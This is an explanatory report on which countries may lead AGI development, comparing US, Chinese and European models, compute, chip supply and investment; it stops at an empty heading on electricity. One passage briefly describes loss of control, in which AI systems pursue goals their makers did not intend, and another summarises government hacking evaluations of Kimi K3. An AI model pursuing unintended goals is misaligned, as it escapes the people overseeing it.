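# Which countries are likely to lead in AGI development, and how leadership by the US, EU, UK or Australia would affect safety

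## What does it mean for a country to lead in AGI development?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Unlike a program that can only play chess, an AGI could write a legal brief, fix software and plan an advertising campaign. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it. The US and Chinese governments treat the outcome as a matter of national strategy, and politicians often talk about a race between countries. Whether it matters which country wins depends on what "winning" means, and people use the word in several different ways.

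### Two definitions, two possible winners

AGI has no settled definition, but an economic one is the most useful for questions about national power. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. This report uses that definition from here on, unless a source gives another. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has a similar definition in its Charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's wording omits "cognitive", so it arguably includes physical labour too, as Negele and colleagues observe, and that would make the definition much harder to meet.

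The main rival definition is psychological. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls a system AGI if it can match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a theory from human intelligence testing to divide cognition into ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things. Much stronger models have come out since, so those totals are out of date, but the scoring rule still shows how much the two definitions differ.

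Suppose an American company builds a system that gets full marks on nine abilities but zero for memory storage, so it scores 90% and fails the test. Businesses might still find ways around the bad memory and give the system most of their office work, which would make it AGI in the economic sense. Now suppose a Chinese laboratory solves the memory problem and its model scores 100%. That model is as able as a well-educated adult, but much less able than a specialist tax lawyer or chip designer. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". Both countries could truthfully claim to have reached AGI first, because they would be using different definitions.

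Which country leads depends partly on how AGI is defined. Negele and colleagues sort the milestones people have in mind into four groups: AI that matches humans at AI research, at the non-physical parts of science generally, at all cognitive work, and at all work including physical work. They think AI could plausibly pass the milestones in that order. A company could automate AI research internally, without any customers and with few outsiders aware of it. Automating physical work would require huge numbers of robots, which favours whichever country can manufacture them.

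The dispute became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the start of the AGI era while conceding that the term is a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to The Hornet, a business newsletter. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, declared that AGI had arrived, the Free Press Journal reported in *'AGI Has Arrived'*. Researchers were less united. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser spoke to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI came with the first large language models, and to Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than today's models need. The race ended years ago if Agüera y Arcas is right, but if Bach is right, it is still open and today's leaders may be ahead in methods that won't produce AGI.

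Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, checked the claim that current systems already are AGI against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic family was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One author did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, Aguilera Briones draws the sensible political lesson that whoever sets the definition also determines when somebody can announce that AGI is here, and such an announcement can move share prices and trigger or delay regulation. Companies therefore have a reason to favour definitions they are about to meet.

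### How developers build models, and how others copy them

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, the developer feeds in enormous amounts of text and other data, and the computer sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the outputs improve. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, costs very little for a single question but a great deal for millions of users or thousands of copies working around the clock.

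A country needs compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, both to train AGI and to run enough copies for it to change much in the country's economy or army. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Many frontier developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, while others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot take them back and no government can switch off every copy. Open weights therefore make a national lead harder to keep, and so does distillation, in which a follower trains its own model on the outputs of a more capable one and gains some of its ability without repeating all of the work.

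### Companies, data centres and governments

A country can be ahead in AGI development because its companies build the best models, because the compute is located on its territory, or because its government can direct the most important developer. These usually go together, but a country can have one without the others.

The lead in AGI could be divided between countries. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, mentions a data centre being built in Abu Dhabi by the Stargate initiative, a joint venture of OpenAI, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Suppose OpenAI trained the first AGI there. For most purposes the US would have the lead, because the developer would be American and the American government could give it orders. But the chips would be in the United Arab Emirates, whose government could stop them directly by cutting the power or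 sending police into the building, while American officials would have to ask. Google DeepMind divides the lead differently, because it has its headquarters in London and an American owner.

Using AI well is different from building it. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Microsoft study of the second half of 2025 in which the United States ranked 24th in the share of people using generative AI, behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. A country can evidently benefit from models built elsewhere. But the decisions that matter for safety come earlier, when the developer chooses what to train, how long to test it and whether to release it. A government's power over the developer therefore probably matters more than the location of the chips or the number of users.

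### Ahead today and first to AGI

A country's lead is usually measured by how long ago its models first reached the level of the follower's current best model. If a Chinese model released in October is the first from China to match an American model released in January, the American lead is nine months.

A lead of some months in current models is evidence about who will build AGI first, but weaker evidence than it looks. Negele and colleagues, writing in late 2025, thought that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. If it emerges late in that period, the current leader would have to stay ahead through years of competition. Negele and colleagues also take seriously the argument that AGI may require several new paradigms, in which case a laboratory with the right idea could overtake the one with the best current model. However, if AI systems take over most of AI research,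 the leader's models will help to build their own successors, and a small lead could grow.

Public comparisons can also miss the best model, because developers use some models inside the company before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. This is called internal deployment. The Hornet recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI credited an "internal model" with a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a famous open problem in the mathematics of fluids. Whether or not the proof holds up, judging OpenAI by its released models would have underestimated it.

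### What a government can do to a developer

A developer's home government, meaning the government of the country where the developer has its headquarters and main staff, has power over the company's people, offices and records. It can inspect premises, subpoena documents, restrict what the company sells and to whom, and requisition what it needs in an emergency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists some milder duties that a government could impose on developers based in its territory: notifying it before a frontier training run, describing their security, reporting large data centres and sharing the results of safety tests. A home government can apply duties like these before anyone outside the company has used the model, so they can cover models deployed only within the company.

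The United States showed in June 2026 how abruptly it can use this power. Days after the American company Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using them. It did so through export controls, which normally apply to goods such as weapons and chips. The order covered citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic had no good way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known American use of export control authority of this kind. Customers regained access to Fable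 5 on July 1, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

The US government has also threatened requisition. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to drop two restrictions from its military contract, one on autonomous weapons and one on mass surveillance. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel the company's cooperation under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The administration then moved to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk instead. A federal judge ruled against the designation, but a Pentagon official insisted in September that it still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Courts do limit a home government's power, though not always promptly.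 Nor is it safe to assume that governments will use this power to make AI safer, since in this case the government wanted to remove restrictions that the developer wanted to keep.

A government may also choose not to use the power it has. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes US Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary scheme for officials to see frontier models before release. The relevant section does not authorise compulsory licensing. At the other extreme, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a government that nationalises its developers, partners with them or starts its own project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that a state project could monopolise the necessary compute, which would in effect ban anyone else from training frontier models.

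Every other government has to rely on market access rules, which set the conditions a developer must meet to offer a model in a country, wherever the developer is based. The EU's AI Act is the best-known example. Such rules can be demanding, and companies will often accept a lot to sell in a large market. But *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a country's rules bind a foreign provider only when it sells into the territory or operates there. They don't reach a developer that stays away because it dislikes the terms, or a model that its developer keeps for internal use in California. Rules about the terms of sale also don't oblige anybody to sell, so they would have done little to help Anthropic's European customers in June 2026.

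### What counts as safety, and how a national lead could affect it

Four kinds of harm matter here. Loss of control covers AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and systems that become too fast or complex for people to manage. Misuse is deliberate harm by people, such as a terrorist using AI to help make a biological weapon. An accident is harm caused by error, without anyone intending it or the AI pursuing the wrong goal. For example, an AI that runs part of a power grid might misread a sensor and cause a blackout. Concentration of power means that whoever controls AGI, whether a company, a government or a few individuals, escapes the checks that other people could once apply. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it prefers a future in which people hold power widely to one in which a handful of companies, presumably including OpenAI, hold it.

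Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. A single state project with every frontier chip in the country would leave terrorists fewer places to obtain a dangerous model, but it would also give one government control of the most powerful technology in the world. So the claim that a country's lead makes AI "safer" is incomplete unless it specifies which danger the lead would reduce.

Which country leads could affect these harms by determining which rules apply to the developer. If the leading company is American, American law determines what officials may inspect and forbid before release. A country with excellent laws but no frontier developer has little power as a home government.

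Leadership could also affect safety by giving the leader more time. A developer that is well ahead can use some of its lead for testing, while one with a rival close behind may feel that it can't. Negele and colleagues expect states that race for AGI to relax safeguards and compress testing. In its Charter, OpenAI raises the same concern about a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions", and promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. The promise doesn't mention the project's country. The safety benefit of extra time depends on the leader using it for safety, which nothing forces it to do.

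Leading can also mean controlling the AGI that results. Negele and colleagues describe a world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which the makers decide who gets access and on what terms. Anthropic's foreign customers experienced this on a small scale when they lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks because of a US government order. The stakes would be higher with AGI, and the character of the government in charge would matter more than its technical competence. A long lead might give a country's developers all the time they need for testing, but it might also leave its government with no rival able to restrain it.

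## Which country's models are ahead now, and by how much?

American models are ahead at the end of 2026, Chinese models are several months behind, and the best European model is much further behind. Few people dispute that order, but analysts disagree about the size of the American lead over China. Estimates range from almost nothing to eight months or more, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what analysts measure.

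### The scores

Two organisations publish well-known overall rankings. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that has topped that index since 2023 has been American.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself, publishes the Intelligence Index. The current version, 5.0.1, averages nine evaluations, giving equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In one evaluation, the model produces reports and spreadsheets for a simulated business project with thousands of source files, and in another it changes the code of real open-source software. Nearly all of the material is in English, so a model gets no credit for being unusually good at Chinese or French.

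Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest reported score, 65. *Claudes neues KI-Modell Fable 5.2 stürmt an die Spitze*, in the Austrian newspaper Heute, says the model launched on November 9 and overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (59) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (57). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives the same score for Fable 5.2. American companies own all four models.

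The leading EU developer, the French company Mistral, is far behind them. Its Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0, a figure that the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) copied from Artificial Analysis on November 2. The model did best in knowledge work (40.6) and worst in science (13.0). Artificial Analysis replaced version 5.0 of the index, which produced this score, a day later, but it kept the same nine evaluations and weights, so it is reasonable to compare 26 with 65. Neither number is comparable with a version 4 score because, as Raschka points out, a change between versions may come from the tests rather than the models.

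China is much closer to the US. In early November, a table on Artificial Analysis' German-language home page, *Unabhängige Analyse von KI*, compared 15 leading models in six professional fields. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, placed between sixth and eighth in every field, scoring 49 to 58. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in every field, scoring 58 to 65. The gap was only three points in strategy and operations, but 14 in engineering. Fable 5.2 had not come out yet, so the American lead is probably larger now.

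Eleven of those 15 models were American and four were Chinese. None came from a British-owned or Australian developer. The closest to a British entry was Gemini, whose developer, Google DeepMind, is American-owned.

The American lead also depends largely on two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark for AI agents that do professional work, their models took the top five places, with scores from 31.1% to 50.6%. Two Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, came next at 16.7%, slightly ahead of two other American models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, at 16.1%. France's Mistral Large 4 got 13.9%.

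### How to turn scores into months

Analysts usually convert a gap in points into time, because you can't tell from points alone how long the follower would need to catch up. They put every model on the same scale and plot the highest score any American model had reached by each date. This line stays flat until a new model beats the record, then jumps. The lag is the time since the line first reached the best Chinese model's score.

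Using this kind of measure, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Some of that variation comes from the timing of releases. Suppose a Chinese model comes out in April, eight months behind. If no better Chinese model appears by July, the measured lag grows to 11 months, even if Chinese laboratories have made excellent progress in private. The lag shrinks suddenly when a new model comes out, so comparisons made on the day of a big Chinese launch show China at its closest.

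They also rely on the weakest evidence. Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026 with apparently frontier-level results, but Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that the model had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably it does real work.

### The US government's estimate of eight months

The most detailed public estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models. CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested at the time, was about eight months behind the American frontier.

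CAISI used a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. If one student answers 20 easy questions and another answers 20 hard ones, the raw totals are equal but the second student is obviously better. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

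p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding, and the chance approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures.

CAISI reports the models' abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek means its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek has a one in ten chance of solving a task, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 has about a six in ten chance.

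DeepSeek's 800 was similar to the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. That's where the eight months come from.

DeepSeek's own technical report gave a much more flattering picture. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's results on individual benchmarks help to explain how the same model could be two months behind or eight:

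| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition maths | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition maths | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
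| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on the first six benchmarks and at least 33 points behind on the last three. Two of those three, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, are held-out tests, whose tasks are not public, so a developer would have had great difficulty training on them. DeepSeek may have come close on the public tests because it had seen the answers. But the public tests, especially the maths ones, are also so easy for current models that they all get nearly full marks, which hides real differences. The table doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

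CAISI (2025) found a similar pattern earlier, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model in late 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one maths competition, 93.1% to 91.8%, but lost on SWE-Bench Verified, 56.2% to 63.0%.

### Is the CAISI estimate fair?

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in how the race looks. The Decoder, an AI news site, said CAISI probably has its own political agenda. It also objected that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while independent measures such as the Artificial Analysis index show it roughly constant.

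CAISI took some precautions against bias. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran DeepSeek with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check the setup. These are good reasons to trust the individual scores.

The weighting is more debatable. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains, and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. Hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each in the table, so each would count for a fifth of the total, while each maths competition would count for a fifteenth. The three tests on which DeepSeek was furthest behind would together get half the weight. (CAISI fitted its trend over time on a larger set of 16 benchmarks, where the shares may differ.) This choice is defensible, since a test on which every model scores 96% is not much use for comparing them. But somebody who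 cared mostly about maths would have ranked DeepSeek slightly above Opus 4.6.

CAISI's formula assumes that each model has a single ability that applies to every task, so a model that is brilliant at maths and mediocre at hacking gets an intermediate score that describes neither skill. Outsiders also can't check PortBench, because CAISI had not published a full description of it when it released the results. Keeping the test secret protects it from cheating, but it means that outsiders have to trust CAISI's results.

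The statistical error, which CAISI put at 28 points either way for DeepSeek, hardly matters by comparison. If GPT-5 was near 800 and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 about eight months later, the American frontier was rising by almost 60 points a month, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress.

The two sides may disagree about whether the gap is widening partly because one measures it in months and the other in points. If American progress speeds up while China stays eight months behind, the gap in points grows even though the gap in months doesn't. China would not be catching up, as some expected, but the growing gap in points wouldn't show that it was slowing down.

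### One model, three different gaps

Whether the Chinese model Kimi K3 is ahead of American models depends on the task. It scored 1,679 on a web design ranking based on human preferences, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. It was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%.

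A third estimate of the gap comes from hacking tests that CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), ran together on Kimi K3 in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the leading American models and somewhat above GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking.

One of their tests measured whether models could turn each of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, because it often completed some of the steps. But it never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The strongest American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

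The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven.

UK AISI and CAISI didn't convert these results into a lead in months. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark, and they warned that it was more uncertain than the other models' scores. They also switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability, so they were comparing Kimi K3 with versions that ordinary customers can't use.

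### Why Stanford said the gap had closed

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (April 2026) reported that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7%. An Associated Press article about China catching up, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), cited Stanford's work and quoted the China specialist Samm Sacks, who called the gap "narrow and fragile".

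The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people are shown two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into Elo-type scores. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

That percentage is meaningless because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary and only differences between scores matter. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's score without changing any prediction about which model would win, yet the American percentage lead would fall to 1.6%, while subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to 8.4%.

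The 39 points do mean something. The expected win rate of the stronger model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

So we would expect voters to prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Stanford HAI was right that an ordinary user might barely notice such a small advantage. But the win rate doesn't directly measure how many months behind the follower is. That depends on how fast the top score rises, so a 40-point gap is a one-month lag if the top score gains 40 points a month and a one-year lag if it gains 40 points a year.

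Stanford HAI's figures can be used to convert the gap in scores roughly into months. The top American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, which is 98 points in 13 months, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap is equivalent to about five months. This estimate depends on progress having been fairly steady, but it falls within Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months and is not far from CAISI's estimate of eight. The data behind the claim that the gap has closed are therefore compatible with a lag of several months.

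Arena also understates differences in ability. Many people ask questions that any good model can answer, so their votes depend on taste. Mistral's best model had 1,416 points in the same ranking, which implies that voters would prefer it to the leader about 38% of the time. On the Artificial Analysis index, which uses long, hard tasks, Mistral's newer model gets less than half of the leader's score. The harder tests are more informative about AGI, because voters can judge whether an answer is pleasant to read but probably not whether a model could carry out a month of research.

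Stanford HAI also claims that the US and China have traded the lead several times since early 2025, while Epoch AI's data show an American model ahead throughout. Both can be right, because Stanford's claim is based on Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences, and Epoch ranks them by benchmark performance. Even on Arena, China's lead was slight. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly matched the top American model briefly in February 2025, but one passage in Stanford's report puts it five points behind and another puts it ahead.

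### What the comparisons miss

These rankings cover only models that people outside the company can test. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS. In testing, the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 alongside Fable 5.2, but only to selected companies, according to Heute. Models used only inside a company are even harder to assess. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real American lead is larger than the public one. But Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, so public data can't show how large the real lead is.

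Developers can also tune their models to do well on famous tests. American developers have been accused of this too. Stanford HAI reports that critics accused Meta of using special variants of Llama 4 to climb the Arena ranking, and perhaps of training on test questions, which Meta disputed. Private tests are the best defence, and Artificial Analysis (2026) built most of version 5 of its index on private datasets for the first time. A country whose developers tune more aggressively will look better on public tests than on private ones, as DeepSeek did. This is one reason to trust CAISI's figure of eight months more than DeepSeek's figure of two. Kyle Chan's estimate, in testimony to a US House committee, that China lags by "several months or more" is suitably broad.

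The gap between countries is easy to confuse with the gap between open and closed models, because Chinese companies lead in open weights and the best American models are closed, but the two gaps differ. In March 2026, the top open model on Arena was China's GLM-5, with 1,454 points. The top Chinese model scored ten points more, so it must have been closed. GLM-5 was 49 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, or six to seven months at the previous year's pace.

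That second gap may matter more for safety than the first. It is roughly the time between when a company first sells a capability under its own control and when anyone can download something similar and remove the safeguards. But not everyone who can download a model can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), so a person with a laptop would have to rent much bigger machines to use it.

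## Which countries have the chips, money, power and people to lead next?

The United States has much more compute and money for AI than any other country, while China has much more electricity. No country has as large a lead in researchers, so the EU, the UK and Australia look stronger in people than in anything else. Advanced chips are the scarcest of these inputs. China can't buy as many as it wants at any price, and without them it can make only limited use of its spare electricity and engineers.

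### Who has the compute?

The answer depends on whether you count the chips in a country, the chips its companies own or the chips its developers use.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest estimate by location, based on customs records. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. An older estimate, for May 2025, gave the US about three-quarters and China 15%. It relied on public information that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected on more than 500 machines, so it could easily miss unannounced data centres.

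*Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the Japanese bank MUFG based on Epoch AI's data, puts the EU's share of AI computing power below 5%. It gives all countries outside the US, China and the EU a combined 5%, so the UK and Australia together have at most that, and probably much less.

The American share is harder to dispute when measured by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

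Counting chips by location gives different results from counting them by owner, because American companies build some of their data centres abroad. Neither method tracks who uses the chips. If a Chinese developer trains a model on chips rented from a Malaysian company in Malaysia, both methods count those chips as Malaysia's.

The 5% figure for China also left out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI has since added to its ownership data. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. The world total was around 20 million, so adding the median raises China's share from just over 5% to about 9%.

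The range is wide because researchers have to guess how much smuggling went undetected. Indictments and news investigations document nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. China also recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of those exports, which suggests about $3 billion worth of chips were hidden from the Malaysian authorities. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, earlier gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone.

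ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* comes closest to measuring use. One of its analysts added up legal shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented Western cloud capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much compute China's AI workloads would need and got 2.8 million. The second analyst admits to a lot of guesswork, so the agreement may be partly luck.

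Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading American developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are uncertain, especially for DeepMind, which could have had between 1.0 and 2.5 million. Even OpenAI's lower bound, 1.25 million, is about as much as all Chinese companies combined had acquired legally or made at home.

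This comparison also suggests how China could catch up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that AI progress depends on the compute in a single project, and that both countries now divide their chips among many companies. If the Chinese government had pooled every chip in the country at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones, the combined project would have had nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI. OpenAI spent roughly half of its compute on serving users, so a Chinese project that did only research could have had about twice as much research compute as OpenAI.

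I would not expect this to work nearly as well in practice. China's chips are of many types and spread across many places, and a large training run needs them to exchange data quickly. Pooling them would also shut down every other Chinese AI service. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so the advantage might not last long. Still, a fivefold or tenfold national lead in compute does less to guarantee a lead in AI if only the trailing country concentrates its chips.

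### Who can make the chips?

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon design much of the rest. But they rely on a few foreign companies to manufacture the chips, according to Stanford HAI. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes virtually every leading AI chip. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to the chips comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

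A war over Taiwan would badly damage American AI development, although TSMC has begun making chips in the US. It would probably hurt China more. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US.

Huawei is China's main alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia sells 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, averaging about 0.6 H100-equivalents each to Nvidia's 3.9. Huawei's total would be about 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much compute, or 6% at the favourable end of the uncertainty range.

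Google's chips widen the gap between the US and China. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice Huawei's estimated output for the whole year.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the first limit on Huawei's chip output. China produces little HBM, and Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as its entire domestic supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

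As China produces more memory, making processors becomes the bigger problem. American export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei plans to compensate by putting more silicon in each package and eventually stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip with stacked circuits isn't due until 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least that year.

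The Council on Foreign Relations separately reached a similar result. Even assuming very fast growth, with Huawei making 4 million chips in 2027, it found that Huawei's output, measured in computing power, would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

These comparisons use performance on paper, but Huawei's software is less mature, so its customers get less of the advertised performance. The comparisons also understate some of Huawei's strengths. It can connect 384 chips into one fast system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and the two companies' chips may be equally good value for tasks that mostly depend on moving data in and out of memory. Huawei's chips could therefore be quite useful for running models even while they lag badly in training them. Chinese laboratories still rely on Nvidia, judging by the skills they ask for in job advertisements.

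### Money

The biggest American technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, compared with $63 billion for the biggest Chinese ones, according to the consultancy BCG (2026). BCG expects the American figure to pass $800 billion in 2026. American start-ups have raised around $380 billion in AI-related venture capital since 2023.

American developers earn more too. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion by August 2026, and Epoch AI puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of that. Revenue pays for the next round of chips and helps persuade investors to lend more.

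Chinese companies get more for their money in some respects, including wages. Fortune (2026) puts the average pay of an AI engineer in China at about $57,000 a year, far below American levels. But wages are a small part of the cost when a single data centre costs billions, so lower pay can't make up for a sixfold difference in capital spending.

The American advantage depends on investors staying optimistic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) observes that AI investment takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction boom. BCG adds that American AI developers, chip designers and cloud companies have agreed more than $1.5 trillion of deals with each other since 2024, so one large failure could spread to the rest. A crash would slow the US more than China because the US depends more on the boom, but the chips American companies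 have already installed would remain.

Comparable figures for the EU, the UK and Australia are hard to find. But none of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute is headquartered there, so developers in these places have to rent compute from American companies or raise the money to build their own.

### Electricity

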